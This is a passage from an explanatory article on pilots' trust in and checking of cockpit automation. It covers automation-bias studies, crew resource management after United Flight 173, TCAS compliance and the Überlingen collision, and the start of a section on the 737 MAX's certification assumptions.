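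The researchers also tried three kinds of instruction. They told some participants they could check the aid's directions, told others they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Participants told they could check followed an average of 3.84 wrong directions out of six, those told they must check followed 3.31, and those taught about the errors followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages made no significant difference.

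None of this reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in their comparison of crews and individuals, published in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, possibly because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts them to look, so they have to keep monitoring the gauges even when all seems well.

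### Accountability

If people check less because they feel that the machine is responsible, holding them accountable for the result might help. The group found some support for this in its experiments with students. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors.

The result for professional pilots was weaker. Mosier and colleagues made some of the pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation, however, were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them.

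The second finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a stronger sense of accountability would make a careless pilot careful. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If airline pilots already expect to answer for their decisions, another reminder would add little, which could explain the lack of an experimental effect.

### What pilots look at

Errors show that a check failed, but not what the pilot was looking at beforehand, which eye tracking can partly show. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) reports where 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour flight in a full-mission simulator. The flight included several events designed to make the automation difficult to follow.

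Mode annunciations are short labels that show what the automation is doing, such as holding an altitude or descending to a new one. In the study, pilots looked at these labels much less than at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude. They often failed to confirm that the automation had accepted a mode they had selected, and often missed mode changes it made by itself.

A pilot can show this pattern without trusting the automation too much. If she watches altitude closely, she is still checking the automation through its effect on the aircraft, and will eventually notice if it does something wrong. But she will notice later than she would have from the label, possibly after the aircraft has left its intended path. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens also attributed some of the problems to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see and to gaps in the pilots' understanding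 of its modes.

Eye tracking has the same weakness as the Berlin click logs. Some pilots looked at a mode annunciation without working out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers could tell only because they also recorded what the pilots did and tested what they knew about the automation.

### Army aviators and their trust ratings

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested whether a trust questionnaire predicts how pilots use automation. The participants were 17 active-duty aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, who had flown an average of about 2,200 hours.

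Each participant completed four trials of about five minutes, doing four tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, which counted as delegation. The system also suggested automation when performance fell below a set level, and accepting the suggestion counted as compliance. Reliance was the total time the automation was on. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

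Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they completed the 12-item scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury to measure their trust at that point. Those with a stronger general tendency reported more trust after the trials. But neither measure predicted how long they used the automation, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they accepted its prompts.

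The type of task was a better predictor of when aviators used the automation. They chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 opportunities and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Each additional 10% of task time with the automation on was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher, but the automation had no measurable effect on how demanding the aviators found the work. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, which would leave them with part of the original workload.

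Ranes and colleagues describe these results as a gap between belief and behaviour and conclude that questionnaires alone are a poor guide to how people use automation. Their practical advice is sound, but the study is too small to show that trust and use are unrelated. With 17 participants, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The repeated trials add some information, but they come from the same 17 people.

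The study also provides little evidence about calibration. The aviators used the 70% and 90% reliable automation about equally. They may have failed to notice the difference, or they may have chosen sensibly, if even the less reliable version did better than an aviator busy with three other tasks. To test calibration, the researchers would at least need to know whether trust was higher in the 90% trials, and they do not report that comparison.

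### When should trust predict use?

Trust did predict use in the original pasteurising-plant experiments, perhaps because the circumstances differed. Workload and other pressures also affect reliance, so defenders of trust ratings can argue that ratings should predict behaviour best when operators are free to choose and have time to think. The plant operators had both when they chose between manual and automatic pump control, but a pilot handling four tasks may switch on the automation simply because she needs help.

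The Army study supports only part of this reply. Aviators switched on the automation without a prompt, but their trust didn't predict delegation, which suggests that free choice isn't enough for trust to predict use. However, they were under time pressure in every trial, so the study couldn't show whether trust would have mattered more if they had been less busy. A better test would give the same pilots the same automation under light and heavy workloads, and compare how well their trust ratings predicted use in each.

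Even if that test supported the reply, questionnaires would be of limited use for judging safety. They might show which automated functions pilots prefer on a quiet flight, but they would be least informative about emergencies, when pilots have little time and a wrong decision can do the most harm. For example, pilots described a sensible rule for checking the false fire warning when they answered the questionnaire, and only the simulator showed that they didn't follow it.

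## Crew resource management: from training crews to observing them

The pilots who shut down an engine on a false fire warning had contrary evidence in the cockpit. Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to use such evidence and what their colleagues know. Airlines began teaching it around 1980, after several accidents in which a crew focused on one problem and neglected the rest of the flight. After one of these accidents, near Portland, Oregon, US investigators recommended the training.

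### United Airlines Flight 173

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people on board, was approaching Portland. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they heard a loud thump and felt the aircraft swing to the right, and the lights that confirm the main gear is locked did not come on. The gear was down and locked, but a corroded part had let the right-hand gear fall freely, which disabled the switch for its light.

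The captain circled at 5,000 feet while the crew investigated. Mechanical indicators on the wings showed that the main gear was down, in which case the flight manual allowed him to land at his discretion. He kept circling so the flight attendants could prepare the passengers in case the gear collapsed, but gave them no deadline. About an hour after the aircraft began circling, it ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

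The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, compared the cockpit recording with the aircraft's fuel use. The table uses figures from the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) and assumes, as the manufacturer estimated, that the engines burned 220 pounds of fuel a minute.

| Time | Fuel left (pounds) | Flying time left |
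|---|---|---|
| 17:12, circling begins | 13,334 | 61 minutes |
| About 17:40, captain calls the airline's maintenance staff | 7,000 | 32 minutes |
| 17:49, fuel-pump lights start to blink | 5,000 | 23 minutes |
| 18:05, planned landing | 4,000 in the captain's plan, about 1,500 at the estimated rate | 7 minutes at the estimated rate |
| About 18:15, engines have stopped | 0 | 0 |

The gauges were accurate, and both the captain and the flight engineer could easily see them. At 17:49, dividing the fuel by the burn rate would have shown that the captain's plan was impossible.

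The other two crew members did talk about fuel. The first officer asked several times how much was left. When the captain planned for another 15 minutes in the air, the flight engineer warned that this would "really run us low on fuel here". He later reported that they had about 3,000 pounds "and that's it". The captain replied by telling him what to do with the fuel pumps after touchdown. The aircraft was then about five nautical miles from the airport and heading away from it, but nobody suggested turning back. When the first engine failed and the first officer told him, the captain asked why.

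The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor and respond to the fuel state. It added that the other two crew members had either not fully understood the danger or not managed to convey it. It is impossible to tell which from the recording, because a first officer who thinks there is enough fuel may ask the same mild question as one who is afraid to contradict his captain.

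Nobody on board had the specific job of watching the fuel. The airline's operations manual already required crew members to alert the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice, but that rule didn't prevent the accident.

United had recently fitted this aircraft with new digital fuel gauges. Readings for individual tanks had to be multiplied by 100, and readings on the similar-looking gauge for total fuel by 1,000. The investigators thought the captain and flight engineer might have confused the two in the last few minutes, when it was too late for the mistake to affect the outcome. The NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, to make sure that crews learned the difference and that engineers who approved such changes considered the risk of confusion. It also asked the FAA to urge airlines to teach "flight deck resource management",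 with an emphasis on participative management for captains and assertiveness for the rest of the crew.

### Studying whole crews

NASA was already studying how crews work under pressure. Smith (1979), a physician and pilot better known as Ruffell Smith, put crews in a simulator and varied their workload. He recorded their errors, their vigilance, and the speed and order of their decisions.

Crews made more errors on average when the workload was higher, but the number varied greatly from crew to crew. The increase was associated with measures of vigilance and the number of days since the last flight, but not with how much pilots' heart rates rose, a sign of physical stress. Decision times and the order of decisions also varied, which Smith thought was related to how well captains managed their resources.

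People often remember this last finding, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment on teamwork would provide. Smith varied workload, not how captains ran their crews, so the captains who delegated well may also have been better pilots or had better colleagues. The study gave researchers a reason to investigate crew management, but it didn't show that teaching it would reduce errors.

In 1979, NASA brought about 70 people from airlines, governments and research groups to a workshop on managing the flight deck. The psychologist Robert Helmreich, who helped shape the field's approach to measurement, argued in his paper on social psychology on the flight deck that a pilot's response depends on both personality and situation, and that researchers would learn most by assessing full crews on full missions. Testing one pilot's technical skill would have revealed little about why Flight 173's crew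 failed, since all three members were qualified and had passed proficiency checks in the year of the crash.

### What the training teaches

Flight 173 illustrates the three habits at the centre of the training.

The first is speaking up. A first officer who is worried about fuel should state the problem and propose an action, rather than ask how much is left: "We have 20 minutes of fuel. We need to turn towards the airport now." The captain should invite such warnings and respond to them. The captain still makes the final decision, but can no longer treat silence as agreement.

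Cross-checking means comparing what one person believes with a second source. The crew could easily have checked the captain's plan to land with 4,000 pounds of fuel against the gauges and the clock. They also needed to divide the work. While one pilot dealt with the landing gear, another could have flown the aircraft and watched the fuel, with authority to end the troubleshooting at an agreed time.

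Later courses taught crews to apply these habits to the automation, managing it much as they would a colleague. For example, a pilot who sets a new altitude in the autopilot says it aloud, and the other pilot confirms it on the display. They then watch whether the aircraft levels off there. If programming the autopilot takes too much attention, one of them should suggest flying by hand.

United launched a comprehensive CRM programme in 1981 and usually gets the credit for being first, although Sellards's *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir* dates that airline's programme to 1979. According to Psych Safety's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, United's course borrowed from corporate management training and included psychological tests and games that had nothing to do with flying. Some pilots dismissed it as "charm school". After a second NASA workshop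 in 1986, the "C" came to stand for "crew" instead of "cockpit" and courses dealt more directly with aviation, though pilots still complained of "psycho-babble".

In *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation*, Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999) justify the training as a way to manage error, a justification they hoped pilots would find easier to accept. Crews use it to avoid errors, to trap those already made, and to limit the consequences of those they fail to trap. On Flight 173, the crew could have avoided the error by setting a deadline for landing, or trapped it with a firm warning at 17:49.

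This also gave researchers a better idea of what to measure. Whether a cockpit is friendly matters less than whether its crew catches mistakes.

### Asking pilots what they think

Helmreich's group began with questionnaires about pilots' attitudes to command, communication and stress. Pilots rate how much they agree with each statement, and researchers compare their answers before and after training. An invented example is "First officers should not question the captain's decisions in an emergency." If pilots disagree with this more strongly after a course, the course may have changed their attitudes.

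A questionnaire is cheap and can reach every pilot at an airline, including those who never have an emergency. But after two days of hearing that first officers should speak up, most people can work out the right answer. The pilots in NASA's false-warning study also knew the right answer, but nearly all of them failed to act on it.

The same score can also mean different things in different cultures. Helmreich and colleagues list the training's failure to generalize across cultures as one of its limitations. A first officer from a country where people rarely contradict their seniors might agree that captains deserve deference, but still know how to warn them tactfully in a way that captains there understand.

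### Rating what crews do

Behavioural markers are observable actions that trained raters score as signs of good or poor teamwork. NOTECHS, short for "non-technical skills", is a European system for rating individual pilots in this way. It has four categories:

- cooperation
- leadership and managerial skills
- situation awareness
- decision making

Each category contains narrower elements, such as workload management, with examples of good and poor behaviour. Raters use a five-point scale from "very poor" to "very good".

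Under workload management, a rater might mark a captain down for leaving nobody to watch the fuel. The first officer of Flight 173 is harder to rate. He asked about fuel more than once, which suggests he was monitoring it, but he didn't press the point. Raters might disagree about whether to give him credit for asking or mark him down for not insisting.

Agreement between raters is therefore essential, but the percentage of matching ratings can exaggerate it. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of pilots at random, without watching them fly. They will both pass the same pilot 81% of the time and both fail the same pilot 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of pilots. Researchers should report how far agreement exceeds chance. Comparing ratings with those of an expert panel also helps, since two raters can agree and both be too generous.

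Even if raters agreed perfectly, showing that the ratings matter for safety would require evidence that crews with better ratings catch more errors. Ideally, someone other than the rater would count the errors, because a rater who sees a flight go badly may decide in hindsight that the teamwork was poor.

### Observing normal flights

Pilots know when they are being tested in a simulator, and may behave better there than on real flights. The line operations safety audit (LOSA) places trained observers in the cockpit on scheduled flights to see how crews normally behave. The audits are "non-jeopardy", which means the airline doesn't use the observations to punish individual pilots.

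Observers record threats, errors and how the crew handles them. A threat is something that complicates the flight but isn't the crew's doing, such as a storm or a faulty indicator light. An error is something the crew does or fails to do. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues combine findings from such audits with a model of how threats and errors develop in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*.

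An observer on Flight 173 would have recorded the gear problem as a threat and the failure to set a deadline as an error. Notes on how the crew handled them would have included the questions about fuel and the captain's replies. On an ordinary flight, an observer might record that a pilot selected the wrong altitude and his colleague noticed before the aircraft began to descend. That event would not appear in accident statistics, but it shows that errors occur and that cross-checking works.

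Audits also have limits. Pilots may take more care with an observer sitting behind them, even one who can't get them into trouble. An observer can also miss an error that the crew misses. And because serious emergencies are rare, audits show a lot about routine checks but very little about what crews do when several things go wrong at once. Simulators are better for studying those situations.

### Does the training work?

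People have asked since the 1979 workshop whether crew resource management training works. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) remarked on this when many airlines and air forces had already invested heavily in the training. Researchers commonly sort the evidence on training into four levels, each harder to measure than the one before: trainees' reactions, what they learn, how they behave afterwards, and the results for the organisation.

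Trainees' reactions are the easiest to measure, since a form at the end of the course is enough, but they are the weakest evidence about safety. The pilots who complained about "charm school" disliked the early courses but may still have learned from them, and a popular course could leave behaviour unchanged. Attitude questionnaires are evidence of learning, but trainees know which answers their instructors want.

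Behaviour is more informative. A good study would compare trained and untrained crews facing the same problem in a simulator, with raters who don't know which crews had the training. Audits before and after a programme could show whether any change carries over to normal flights. Studies have associated CRM programmes with better risk management, but airlines that invest in this training may also have better maintenance, newer aircraft or stricter procedures, which could explain the association.

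The effect on accidents is the hardest to establish because accidents are so rare. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights. It should expect five accidents in ten years, or 2.5 if CRM halves the rate. Even if the training does nothing, the airline has about a 12% chance of two or fewer accidents in that decade, so a decade with only two would be weak evidence that the training worked.

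Combining data from many airlines would provide a larger sample, but it would not make the effect of CRM easier to isolate, because aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control also improved as CRM spread. Regulators in the United States and Europe now require CRM training for commercial pilots, which leaves few untrained crews to compare with trained ones.

Accounts of individual accidents offer another kind of evidence. Al Haynes, the captain of United Airlines Flight 232, credited CRM with helping to save many of those on board when his crippled aircraft crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. His account makes it plausible that the training can help in an emergency, but we can't know how an untrained crew would have done on the same flight. People also examine teamwork less closely on the many flights where poor coordination does no harm.

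### Trust between people, or trust in machines?

CRM mostly concerns how far crew members trust and challenge each other. A high score for cooperation therefore doesn't show that a pilot's trust in the autopilot is calibrated, because two pilots can communicate well and still share a mistaken belief about what the autopilot will do. On Flight 173, the fuel gauges were right and the crew failed to act on them, so the accident wasn't a case of overtrust in a machine.

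Defenders of CRM can reply that a crew detects misplaced trust in a machine much as it detects misplaced trust in a captain, by checking what it has been told against another source. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so occupied with a landing-gear light that they didn't notice their autopilot was no longer holding altitude. If one of them had been assigned to watch the altimeter, he could have caught the problem even if the others trusted the autopilot.

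First Air Flight 6560, which crashed at Resolute in northern Canada in 2011, involved both kinds of trust. A compass problem gave the crew a wrong heading, but the satellite navigation and instrument landing systems, which didn't depend on the compass, indicated that they were off course. The first officer tried several times to alert the captain, who dismissed the warnings. Better communication might have exposed the faulty heading.

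The reply is convincing because of that independence, which isn't guaranteed. If both pilots read the same faulty display, each can confirm the other's mistake, and a rater may score the exchange as good cross-checking. In Skitka's study, pairs of students caught no more of their automated aid's failures than students working alone, so a second person doesn't necessarily provide an independent check.

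Observers could learn more about trust in automation from CRM measures if they recorded what the crew checked and what they checked it against. Suppose an audit finds that crews verify 90% of altitude settings but only 50% of the changes the autopilot makes by itself. If the autopilot's own changes cause more problems, crews are wrong to check them less often, though the audit wouldn't show whether misplaced trust was the reason.

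## Collision-avoidance advisories: when a rule sets how far pilots must trust the machine

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last resort in case air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. Crew resource management teaches pilots to check one source against another, but TCAS is an exception because it issues instructions so late that a crew who stop to check may not have time to avoid a collision. Regulators have decided in advance how pilots should respond to these instructions, and radar can show whether they do.

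### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

Once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders automatically reply with their altitude. It calculates their distance from how long the reply takes, then projects the flight paths forward in straight lines. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe what happens if the paths come too close:

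1. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude, the crew hear "traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre.
2. If the danger persists, TCAS compares a climb with a descent and selects whichever would leave more space between the aircraft.
3. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units select the same direction, the one with the higher identification number switches.
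4. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the predicted collision, each crew receives a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and a display shows the vertical speed they need. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand.

TCAS doesn't advise turns, because it can't measure the other aircraft's bearing accurately enough to choose between left and right.

To compare a climb with a descent, TCAS must predict how the pilot will fly. Its calculation allows five seconds for the pilot to react, then applies an acceleration of 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

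Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, 25 seconds from collision. A crew who respond as assumed will climb about 460 feet in that time, compared with about 335 feet for a crew who take ten seconds to react. If both crews respond as assumed, one climbing and one descending, the aircraft pass about 920 feet apart. If one crew descend as advised and the other descend instead of climbing, the aircraft stay at the same height and collide.

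Kuchar and Drumm estimated the effect of one crew's choice by simulating encounters in European airspace. They counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk was about 2% of what it would have been without TCAS when both crews followed their advisories, and 23% when one crew did not respond. A pilot who ignores an advisory she thinks is unnecessary therefore also endangers the people in the other aircraft, whose crew can't know what she has decided.

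### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both and was also guiding a third aircraft from a different screen. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone line.

The timeline below draws on the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, and the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

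| Time | Tupolev 154 | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb, but crew follow the controller | TCAS advises a descent, and crew follow it |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report their descent while controller is busy with the third aircraft |
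| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had objected to the descent because the TCAS instruction was "climb". A colleague replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot repeated the instruction five seconds before the collision. He had spoken up, as crew resource management teaches, but his colleagues deferred to a controller who had less information about the encounter than TCAS. The controller told them the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was approaching from their left.

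The Tupolev crew's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional instrument, while the 757 operator's manual clearly required its crews to follow TCAS. Investigators concluded that each crew had followed its own training, so too little trust in TCAS does not fully explain the Tupolev crew's actions. The BFU listed incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes.

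Obeying TCAS didn't save the 757 crew either. TCAS can reverse its advisories if an encounter gets worse, which here would have meant telling the Tupolev to descend and the 757 to climb. But only the unit with the lower identification number could start a reversal, and that was the Tupolev's. Its calculation used the climb it had advised instead of the descent the crew were flying, so until the last few seconds it predicted that the aircraft would miss each other. Kuchar and Drumm found that letting the 757's unit start a reversal probably wouldn't have prevented the collision, because the software blocked reversals when aircraft were within 100 feet vertically, as these two were throughout.

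Researchers funded by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, proposed removing the 100-foot condition and making TCAS check whether its own aircraft was following the advisory. In simulations of similar encounters, these changes increased separation in 92% of the cases they affected. They prevented a near-collision in 22% and caused one in 2%. TCAS version 7.1 revised the reversal logic, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) assesses that version.

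### Which instruction prevails

The BFU concluded that a resolution advisory should have the highest priority, because TCAS issues one only when other safeguards, including the controller, have not worked well enough. Stopping to consult the controller would use up the time needed to avoid a collision.

The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization now requires pilots to follow an advisory unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft, according to OPSGROUP, an association for people who work in flight operations. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* says EUROCONTROL took the same position after the BFU's report. The exceptions are necessary because TCAS can't detect terrain, bad weather or aircraft without transponders.

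It is harder to settle whether pilots should also make an exception when they can see the other aircraft. Kuchar and Drumm report that US pilots may disregard an advisory if a controller has let them keep their distance by sight. But according to FlightGlobal, the pilots' association IFALPA warns that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on their display, and says pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. In the 25-second example, a crew who did nothing would still benefit from the 460 feet of separation created by the other crew, but flying the wrong way would cancel it out.

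### What radar shows

Aircraft automatically send details of their advisories to ground radar, so researchers can compare each one with what the aircraft did next. Lincoln Laboratory monitored the airspace around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. Kuchar and Drumm report that only 13% of responses to climb advisories were as fast and strong as TCAS assumed. Another 63% were in the right direction but too slow or too weak, and 24% were in the wrong direction.

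A more recent study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), examined a year of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busiest part of European airspace and scored the same advisories in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory requires. Method B also considers how the aircraft was moving when the advisory began and how quickly that motion could have changed.

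| | As required | Too weak or slow | No response | Wrong direction | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, climb advisories | 13% | 63% | – | 24% | – |
| Europe, climb advisories, Method A | 22% | 58% | – | 18% | 3% |
| Europe, climb advisories, Method B | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Europe, all scored advisories, Method A | 38% | 24% | – | 34% | 5% |
| Europe, all scored advisories, Method B | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

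(The last row leaves out advisories to level off that lasted less than 16 seconds, but including them barely changes the percentages.)

The choice of method matters most for the wrong-way responses. If an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS advises a climb, a pilot who responds exactly as assumed will still be descending slightly after eight seconds. Method A does not count her as following the advisory, but Method B does. A pilot told to level off may be slowing her climb but still climbing, and Method A can count this as flying the wrong way.

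*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international air traffic controllers' association IFATCA, quotes the 34% figure and calls the trend alarming. Michalski and Drozdowski themselves suspect that Method A overcounts wrong-way responses, but say that confirming this would require data recorded on the aircraft. Method A's figure falls to 17% when responses are measured 12 seconds into advisories that lasted at least that long, which also suggests that many of these pilots were late rather than disobedient.

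Even so, compliance was poor by either method. No more than about a third of pilots complied with advisories to climb or descend, whenever the researchers measured it. Pilots in level flight did worst. Of the 38 told to climb or descend, 24 made no measurable response within eight seconds.

These standards are so strict that either method would probably have scored the 757 crew's response at Überlingen as too weak. The crew disconnected the autopilot about two seconds after the advisory but took another 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute. Yet FlightGlobal describes them as the only party to escape criticism.

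Airlines can measure compliance more precisely from the data their aircraft record. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, written with EUROCONTROL, sets out a standard for doing this, and Method A is based on that standard. But commercial and legal obstacles limit researchers' access to these recordings, and the European radar data updated only every four seconds.

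The link between compliance and safety is harder to see in real encounters than in simulations. When TCAS advised a descent, aircraft whose crews complied passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 60 feet for those that went the wrong way. Those averages come from only four and two cases, respectively.

### Unnecessary advisories

Kuchar and Drumm warn that needless advisories may lead pilots to distrust TCAS and ignore it. Around Boston, radar recorded one advisory for every 116 flight hours. Many involved aircraft whose pilots were safely keeping apart by sight, for example while approaching parallel runways. TCAS could not detect that they were doing so. Pilots sometimes switch TCAS to a warning-only mode on such approaches to avoid unwanted advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% of airline flights were in that mode above 10,000 feet,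 and believe most of those crews had selected it by mistake.

Boston pilots followed climb advisories less often than European pilots, as we would expect if unnecessary advisories reduce compliance. But the studies used different criteria and took place more than a decade apart. Pilots who could see the other aircraft might also have disregarded an advisory without having lost any trust in TCAS.

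Unnecessary advisories can't easily explain the European results. The radar data contain 1,256 initial advisories in over nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one roughly every ten years, too rarely to grow tired of them. Lack of practice seems at least as likely an explanation. Seeing the other aircraft doesn't explain the results well either, since pilots responded too weakly to 20 of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet, where they are less likely to see other traffic in time.

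An advisory can also seem unnecessary when the crew already plan to do what it says. About 65% of the European advisories told pilots to level off, typically because they were approaching their assigned altitude quickly and another aircraft was at the next level. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay their response until they reach the assigned altitude.

Older versions of TCAS made these encounters more confusing by announcing "adjust vertical speed" without specifying up or down. AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) reports that such advisories made up nearly two-thirds of the European total. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off" (AeroSafety World, 2011). Some wrong-way responses may therefore have come from poor wording rather than distrust. Airbus has since developed one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace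 and another that helps crews fly them correctly.

### Calibration by regulation

Most advisories do not prevent a collision, even when TCAS works as designed. Kuchar and Drumm put the rate of mid-air collisions at about one per 100 million flight hours. Suppose there would be 50 collisions in those hours without TCAS, so that it prevents 49. At the European rate, crews would receive about 14,000 advisories in the same hours, so about 1 in 285 would prevent a collision.

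A pilot who thinks a particular advisory is probably unnecessary may therefore be perfectly calibrated. She should still follow it, because a needless change of altitude usually does far less harm than a collision, and because the other crew's manoeuvre depends on hers.

The regulator makes this comparison for all pilots and sets the right level of compliance at almost 100%. An individual pilot only has to recognise the few situations in which the rule lets her do something else. In NASA's simulator, by contrast, pilots who received the false engine-fire warning had other indications to check, and no second crew's escape depended on an immediate response.

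Radar studies measure compliance with this rule, not trust, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply.

The rule also makes the regulator, rather than the pilot, responsible for judging whether trust is warranted, and the regulator needs good evidence that following TCAS is safer than the alternatives. Simulations provide some evidence, but the benefit they predict depends heavily on how pilots respond. Assumed response times also mattered in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The TCAS software itself also assumed a pilot response. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's unit kept predicting a safe outcome because its calculation included a climb that the crew never made.

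## The Boeing 737 MAX: the pilot response that certification assumed

Engineers who certify an aircraft system have to judge how serious each possible failure would be, which often depends on how the pilots respond. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Crews on two flights did not respond that way, and 346 people died.

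### How a failure gets its rank

Manufacturers rank possible failures by severity, and each rank has a limit on how often such a failure may occur. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposal to update the US rules, defines the ranks partly by how a failure affects the crew.

| Rank | Typical effect | How rare it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work, well within the crew's abilities | – |
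| Major | Significantly more work or smaller safety margins | Remote |
| Hazardous | So much work or distress that the crew may not do their tasks accurately or completely | Extremely remote |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never the result of a single failure |

The FAA certified the MAX under guidance from 1988, which used similar reasoning. Engineers usually take "remote" to mean no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours and "extremely improbable" to mean no more than about once in a billion.

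The same equipment fault can be much more dangerous if some crews fail to correct it. In a hypothetical example, a faulty sensor moves the controls once in every 100,000 flight hours. If every crew corrects the movement, the fault is rare enough to meet the limit for a major failure. But if one crew in 100 loses control, the fault causes a crash every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

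### MCAS and its assumptions

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked.

MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high enough reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors made MCAS move the stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

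Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, including if it moved the stabiliser as far as it was able to. It ranked this failure as major in normal flight, based partly on four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it with the normal flight controls, without a special procedure.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
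- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the force needed on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had memorised in training.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. The guidance on control forces also said "immediate", without giving a number of seconds. Abbott (2021), in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*, lists later recommendations from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators that examined the MAX's certification. The panel wanted the FAA to establish appropriate times for pilots to recognise a problem and react, and to review its use of three seconds for aircraft that are out of trim. (An aircraft is in trim when it holds its attitude without the pilot pushing or pulling on the controls.)

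### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as far and as fast as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to this movement, regardless of the cause.

One test of this kind can cover many faults that have the same effect on the stabiliser. But a faulty angle-of-attack sensor can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and make the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The tests included none of these effects, which occurred on all three flights that the NTSB examined.

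| | Simulator test | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | Not simulated | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
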